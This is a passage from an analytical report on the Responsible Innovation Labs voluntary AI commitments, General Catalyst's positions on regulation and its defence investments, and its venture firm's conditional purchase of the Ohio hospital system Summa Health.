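Nobody appears to have published figures on what the commitments cost a startup. Following them takes staff time for meetings and tests, though a careful company would do some of that anyway, and a founder can sign and do nothing at almost no cost. If the pledge binds nobody, it is hardly a heavy burden in itself, so the accelerationists' case rests mainly on the laws that might follow and on what individual investors choose to demand. Adams names one startup that has used RIL's resources, Humanitas, which makes AI tools for nonprofits. Its chief executive was due to describe the experience at a conference, but one company that RIL picked as a speaker is weak evidence about startups in general.

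### Compliance since 2023

No public data show whether signatories have kept their promises. At the launch, Bansal hoped that founders and investors would check on each other. Both have a reason to keep quiet. A founder who accuses an investor may need that investor's help in the next funding round, and an investor who exposes a portfolio company lowers the value of its own stake.

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) does not appear to have published a progress report or an audit. The resources it lists from after the launch are an elections playbook for startups, a note on the 2024 American election and, in June 2025, an essay on growth. Other investors have reported more. After three years of effort, a coalition that presses companies on ethical AI published individual companies' responses in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025). Startups disclose less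 than large companies do, so this would be harder for RIL. But it could at least send signatories a yearly questionnaire and publish the names of those who answered.

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) has turned instead to what it calls "coaching, content, and community". The Startups and Society Initiative, which made free tools for founders, merged into RIL and saw the attacks on responsible innovation as an encouraging sign that the idea was catching on. RIL planned an invitation-only summit for September 2025, and its *EDGES by RIL* page now lists the summit as a past event. The advertised topics included AI adoption, founders' hard decisions and risk strategies for regulated markets.

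Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) scheduled *How We Build*, a private discussion of data centres, for June 2026. The speakers included the mayor of San Antonio and the head of a labourers' council, the kind of outsiders missing from the core group that drafted the commitments. RIL did not advertise the discussion as a check on the commitments. Coaching may help founders more than a pledge does, but it happens in private, so outsiders have nothing to inspect.

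The 2026 survey covers venture investors in general, not RIL's signatories. Reframe Venture, a network for responsible investment, ran it with the Project Liberty Institute and ImpactVC between September 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 56 venture investors and interviewed 30 venture investors and limited partners. According to Project Liberty, 73 percent of respondents, or about 41 people, believed that companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83 percent of those with more than five years' experience.

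Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) explains that the organisers distributed the survey through Reframe Venture and ImpactVC. People who join such networks are likely to favour responsible AI already. ImpactAlpha reported that venture firms still had gaps in their knowledge and found it hard to commit resources while the subject kept changing.

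There is some indirect evidence that RIL's protocol had not become standard practice. In 2025 Paul Fehlinger of the Project Liberty Institute said that most venture capitalists were "just starting to grapple" with responsible data and AI governance. That December the institute and its partners released a set of due diligence questions for venture investors, which they later called the first practical framework designed for venture investing. RIL had published its own guide for startups and investors two years earlier. The institute was promoting its own product, but its claim to be first may be fair, because RIL's guide is mostly about what startups should do. Still, the institute and its partners had worked with more than 200 venture funds, and they would probably have noticed if RIL's signatories had been using the commitments routinely in due diligence.

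## Taneja on government rules, competition with China and the Summa Health purchase

When Taneja announced the commitments in November 2023, most of Silicon Valley was denouncing the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed two weeks earlier. Taneja thought his colleagues were overreacting. He wrote that the order was, for now, "largely just reporting requirements", although it might grow into regulation that slowed innovation and made American companies uncompetitive. He urged investors not to be "antagonistic towards D.C." and to hold themselves accountable for what they funded. He also admitted that it was hard to think of rules that would stop malicious uses of AI without slowing the technology down.

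This position fits both purposes that people saw in the pledge. The Commerce official called it a "bridge to regulation", while Axios saw an attempt to head off regulation, which it attributed to investors' fears for innovation and their returns. An industry can pursue both by helping officials write a mild law so that they don't write a strict one. General Catalyst's later requests to Congress, which are based on a theory about competition with China, give a better idea of how much regulation it would accept.

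### Global resilience

Taneja developed the theory with the journalist Fareed Zakaria. In February 2023 they argued in *Harvard Business Review* that American dominance was ending and great powers were competing again. A month later, General Catalyst's *Building Globally Resilient Systems for a New World Order* (2023) turned their essay into an investment plan. "Global resilience" is the firm's term for a shift in which countries and companies give up some efficiency and openness for safety, stability and control. The firm expects this shift in health care, defence, energy, manufacturing and finance. It cites semiconductors, where the United States had announced a $280 billion plan to rebuild production at home. Projects of that size need public money and permission, so a firm that invests in them has a reason to stay on good terms with governments.

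Taneja and Zakaria applied the argument to AI that September, urging the United States to outpace China. Confino quotes their prediction of "two hermetically sealed ecosystems", an open one associated with democracy, privacy and individual rights and a closed one that serves state control. If they are right, a rule that slows an American company also helps an authoritarian rival. But the same reasoning could be used against almost any safeguard, because almost all of them take time. It is also hard to reconcile with the essay's contrast between the two ecosystems, because privacy and individual rights usually depend on laws that companies would find inconvenient.

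The firm had already invested in the American weapons maker Anduril in 2017, after the internal debate and ethics memo described earlier. In 2023 it led a €209 million round for Helsing, a German military AI company. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Helsing* praises Helsing's attention to transparency and human oversight as a "blueprint" for responsible AI. Helsing was then working on electronic warfare for the Eurofighter jet, and had kept staff in Ukraine since 2022 to support front-line operations.

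General Catalyst promised not to invest in "day one" offensive systems, meaning those used to strike first. The promise is more definite than anything in the AI pledge because it names a kind of deal the firm will refuse. It is still hard to apply, because some products have both uses. Software that helps a fighter jet survive enemy radar is useful in a first strike and in the response to one, and the air force that buys it decides how to use it. The firm also interprets the limit itself. In 2024 it set up a committee on defence and risk, with a former chief operating officer of the CIA and a retired army general as founding members, but the committee only advises the firm.

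### What the firm has asked of Congress

Teresa Carlson, a former Amazon and Microsoft executive, presented the theory at a Senate forum on AI and national security three weeks after the pledge's launch. Carlson (2023), in *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement*, repeated the prediction of two ecosystems and said the most important thing Washington could do was to encourage "pro-innovation and uniform regulatory schemes" among its allies. Her list of allies included Canada, Japan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. General Catalyst had a commercial as well as a strategic interest in this, because it backs AI and defence companies on both sides of the Atlantic, which could all sell abroad more easily under similar rules.

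Even in a race, Carlson wanted militaries to use AI only once it was ready and with enough human involvement, because mistakes made in haste would set back its adoption everywhere. She also asked the government to help pay for computing power, whose cost favoured large companies. Near the end she cited the commitments and said the firm did not make such requests "without offering our own commitments and investments". Here the pledge was part of a bargain in which investors offer good conduct and ask for public money and friendly rules.

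In 2024 the firm founded the General Catalyst Institute to advise governments and represent its startups, with Carlson as president. General Catalyst listed recommendations on responsible AI policy among the institute's first projects. Washington AI Network's *General Catalyst CEO Hemant Taneja and General Catalyst Institute President Teresa Carlson* (2024) records the launch, where Carlson argued for light regulation and warned that startups could not afford to follow different rules in every state and country. She also thought that going slower at first could save time later. She recalled that when she was at Amazon, the government suddenly wanted technology companies to slow down over facial recognition, and the companies had to stop and ask it for help with standards.

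Taneja was less specific at the same event. Asked what the firm tells founders about future AI rules, he called the moment "peak ambiguity" and advised them to go back to their core values. He criticised technology companies for treating official attention as proof of success and dealing with the problems afterwards. These remarks are consistent with what he said in 2023, but they do not specify which rules he would support. In November 2025 the institute announced its first policy summit, on American resilience, hosted by Taneja and Carlson. General Catalyst Institute's *The Summit on U.S. Resilience* (2025) lists applied AI among its five themes.

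Marc Bhargava, a managing director, gave the firm's fullest statement on domestic law when he testified before a House subcommittee on 21 May 2025. In *Testimony of Mr. Marc Bhargava*, Bhargava (2025) preferred a national framework to "a patchwork of state policies". He said that premature or inflexible rules could drive innovation abroad, but that having no guardrails could cause real harm and erode public trust.

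Bhargava said little about what the national framework should contain. He recommended that investors demand transparency and work to reduce bias before a startup has found its market, and that startups adopt model cards, audits and red teaming early "as an industry best practice". These two recommendations closely resemble the Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) protocol, which he did not mention. He also wanted government, industry, universities and civil society to write standards together, and the government to pay for research and provide sandboxes, where companies can try products under supervision. None of this would place a legal duty on AI companies, so a national law based on his list would replace stricter state rules with voluntary practices.

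Bhargava cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as the precedent, crediting it with giving the internet a national framework instead of scattered state laws on privacy and fraud. But the Act did not settle online privacy, and California and other states later passed general privacy laws. The Act also lifted the limit on radio ownership, which led to the standardised playlists that Taneja and Maney complained about in *Unscaled*.

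The United States still has no such framework. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An executive order in December 2025 called for a federal framework that would override state laws. In *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards*, the AI Now Institute warns that a weak framework would amount to a ban on stronger state rules. Congress was still divided over the states' powers in August 2026, according to a Fortune (2026) commentary that also dismissed fears of a patchwork of state laws as unrealistic. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticize Washington for regulating the most advanced AI with laws written for other industries.

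### Responsible AI in medicine

Taneja has invested in health care longer than in any other field, and it is where he has most firmly rejected releasing products early and fixing them later. His firm's example of a better method is Hippocratic AI, a portfolio company whose software talks to patients. The American Hospital Association's *General Catalyst's 4 Priorities for Health Care* (2023) reports that medical professionals supervised the training of the company's models, and that the company releases software for a given role only when people who do that job judge it ready. This test is stricter than any in the commitments because the people who do the job, such as nurses, can block a release. However, it covers only readiness at release, and a hospital also needs to know how the software performs on its own patients a year later.

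General Catalyst calls its aim in medicine "health assurance", meaning care that is cheaper, easier to reach and more concerned with preventing illness. By 2023 it was working with 19 hospital systems. It complained that hospitals were buying separate products for separate problems, and it wanted to build systems that worked together.

In October 2023 Taneja announced that a new General Catalyst company, the Health Assurance Transformation Corporation (HATCo), would buy a hospital system. According to the American Hospital Association's *4 Takeaways on General Catalyst’s Plan to Acquire Summa Health* (2024), the system would serve as a "proving ground" for portfolio companies' technology. By January 2024 HATCo had chosen Summa Health, a nonprofit in Akron, Ohio, with about 8,000 employees. Taneja later told Martin and Nieva (*Venture, Capitalized*, 2025) that he meant to transform Americans'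 access to care by buying and running a hospital.

Summa had an unusual advantage for this purpose because it owns an insurer, SummaCare, as well as hospitals. Axios (2024) reported that this structure would let General Catalyst encourage cheaper, preventive care and still make money. Summa's insurance business already gains when patients stay well, whereas Livongo's founders had to search for customers with that incentive. But an insurer also saves money when it refuses to pay for treatment. Jeff Barge, a member of the local group Summa Is Not For Sale, told Signal Akron that this was "a particular danger when a hospital owns its own insurer".

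### The sale and Ohio's conditions

Ohio law requires the attorney general's approval before a nonprofit health care organisation can become a for-profit business. The attorney general mainly considers whether the nonprofit's directors have acted properly, whether the charity is getting full market value, and whether the proceeds will serve the original charitable purpose. After HATCo and Summa gave notice of the sale in November 2024, Attorney General Dave Yost's office demanded contracts, accounts and sworn statements, interviewed interested parties, and hired an independent valuation expert.

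Yost approved the sale on 18 June 2025, subject to ten conditions. The Ohio Attorney General's *Conditional Approval of Proposed Transaction by Nonprofit Health Care Entity* (2025) raised the price from $485 million to $515 million by adding $15 million in cash and $15 million in HATCo shares. A new charitable foundation receives the shares and the money left after paying off Summa's debts. Most of the foundation's directors must have had no tie to Summa or its buyer in the past five years, and the foundation may not give money to the hospitals.

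The purchase agreement already contained most of HATCo's promises about running the hospitals. HATCo agreed to spend at least $350 million on the system within five years and $200 million more within seven, to continue treating patients on the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, and to keep all employees for at least a year. Other promises can change only with local consent.

| HATCo's promise | Whose consent it needs to depart from it |
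|---|---|
| Keep Summa's policy on free and reduced-price care | A majority of the board's three community members |
| Keep behavioural health, obstetrics, emergency and trauma services | A majority of the board's three community members |
| Maintain support for medical education and research | A majority of the board's three community members |
| Not sell or close a hospital or other major part of the business for ten years | The foundation, in writing |
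| Not change control of HATCo for ten years | The foundation, in writing |

Yost's most important addition lets the state enforce HATCo's continuing obligations under the agreement for ten years. HATCo must cooperate with investigations, hand over data that would allow an independent check, and report to the attorney general each year on its compliance. The Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Approves Conditional Sale of Summa Health* (2025) refers to "enforceable commitments".

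The protection has gaps. Two of the three community members can agree to end an essential service, and the foundation's right to nominate those members lasts only ten years. If HATCo buys another hospital in Ohio, it may have to notify the attorney general, but the notice gives the state no new power to block the purchase.

### Objections and replies

Barge had opposed the sale for months and thought even the higher price was too low. But in June 2025 he told Signal Akron that he was pleased with the enforcement provisions, and he called the foundation's shares "innovative". By the time the sale closed in October, he was accusing Summa of secrecy about how much money the foundation would receive. Ben Sutton, Summa's chief operating officer, said the figure would take months to settle. Summa had $850 million in debt, more than the cash price, so it had to use some of its other assets to help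 repay it.

J.B. Silvers, an emeritus professor of finance at Case Western Reserve University, was more enthusiastic. He found the terms "surprisingly in favor of the community" and doubted that Summa could have survived alone for long. He also thought the foundation's shares would give it a say in the hospital's operations, but the shares carry no votes. The foundation's influence comes from its rights to refuse consent and to nominate community members.

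General Catalyst told its critics that this was not an ordinary private equity deal, in which a firm buys a company, often with borrowed money, and tries to sell it at a profit within a few years. MobiHealthNews' *General Catalyst's HATCo acquires Summa Health for $485M* reports that the firm stressed innovation instead. Silvers argued more convincingly that HATCo would hurt itself by stripping Summa of cash, because it hopes to sell what it develops in Akron to hospitals elsewhere, and a failed hospital would put them off. The agreement also guards against a common way of extracting cash, in which the owner sells a hospital's buildings and leaves the hospital to pay rent on them. This reasoning is persuasive about the hospitals' survival, but less so about decisions on individual patients' care, which buyers in other cities would never see.

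### Summa under its new owner

The sale closed on 1 October 2025, making Summa the first health system wholly owned by a venture capital firm, according to KFF Health News' *Summa Health Is First Health System Wholly Owned By Venture Capital Firm*. Fierce Healthcare's *General Catalyst's HATCo closes $515M acquisition of Summa Health* describes the former nonprofit as a "taxed subsidiary". The change brings in tax revenue, but it removed some employees from federal programmes that help nonprofit workers repay student loans. Taneja called the arrangement "a blueprint for the healthcare industry".

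HATCo, the new owner, spent most of the first nine months stabilising the organisation. Summa's primary care doctors received software that listens to appointments, which Sutton said should save them an average of 45 minutes a day. In August 2026 HATCo named the first eight technology companies that would work with Summa. Becker's Hospital Review's *Summa Health to partner with 8 HATCo tech companies on transformation* reports that General Catalyst backs all eight. They include Hippocratic AI; Aidoc, which analyses medical images; and Commure, which Taneja helped to start. A ninth General Catalyst company, Percepta, is building a system to connect them. Jennifer Eslinger, a hospital executive from Rochester, New York, was due to take over as Summa's chief executive in September.

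RIL's supporters expected business customers to demand trustworthy AI, but at Summa, General Catalyst owns the customer and also holds stakes in the suppliers. Axios (2026) reported that the suppliers hope to use Summa to challenge established companies in hospital billing and medical note-taking. A public failure there would therefore hurt General Catalyst's other investments, which gives the firm a strong reason to fix faults but also a reason to keep quiet about them.

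### Enforcement in Ohio and under the pledge

Ohio's attorney general, an elected official, can demand evidence from HATCo and take legal action if it breaks a promise about Summa. Yost's approval sets no fixed fine, so the consequences of a breach would depend on how strictly future attorneys general enforce the terms. HATCo writes its own yearly report, but submits it to an official who can investigate. Signatories of the AI commitments, by contrast, check their own conduct and risk only embarrassment if they are found to have broken a commitment.

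Ohio had bargaining power that few startup investors face. Summa's assets belonged to a charity, and the law let Yost refuse the sale. The review took seven months from notice to approval, too long for a startup with eight months of money to wait for permission to raise more. General Catalyst could wait, and it called the approval a "significant milestone". Its acceptance of ten years of supervision shows that binding conditions need not drive away a determined investor, but it is weaker evidence of what a six-person company could bear.

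None of the ten conditions mentions AI. Yost was protecting a charity's assets, so the state can act if HATCo closes the maternity ward without consent, but the conditions give it no specific power over a program that ranks patients badly. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many diagnostic imaging tools but generally not scheduling or billing software. For those products, patients depend largely on Summa's staff and General Catalyst's voluntary standards. Because General Catalyst owns Summa outright, it could require independent tests of every product the hospitals use and publish the results.
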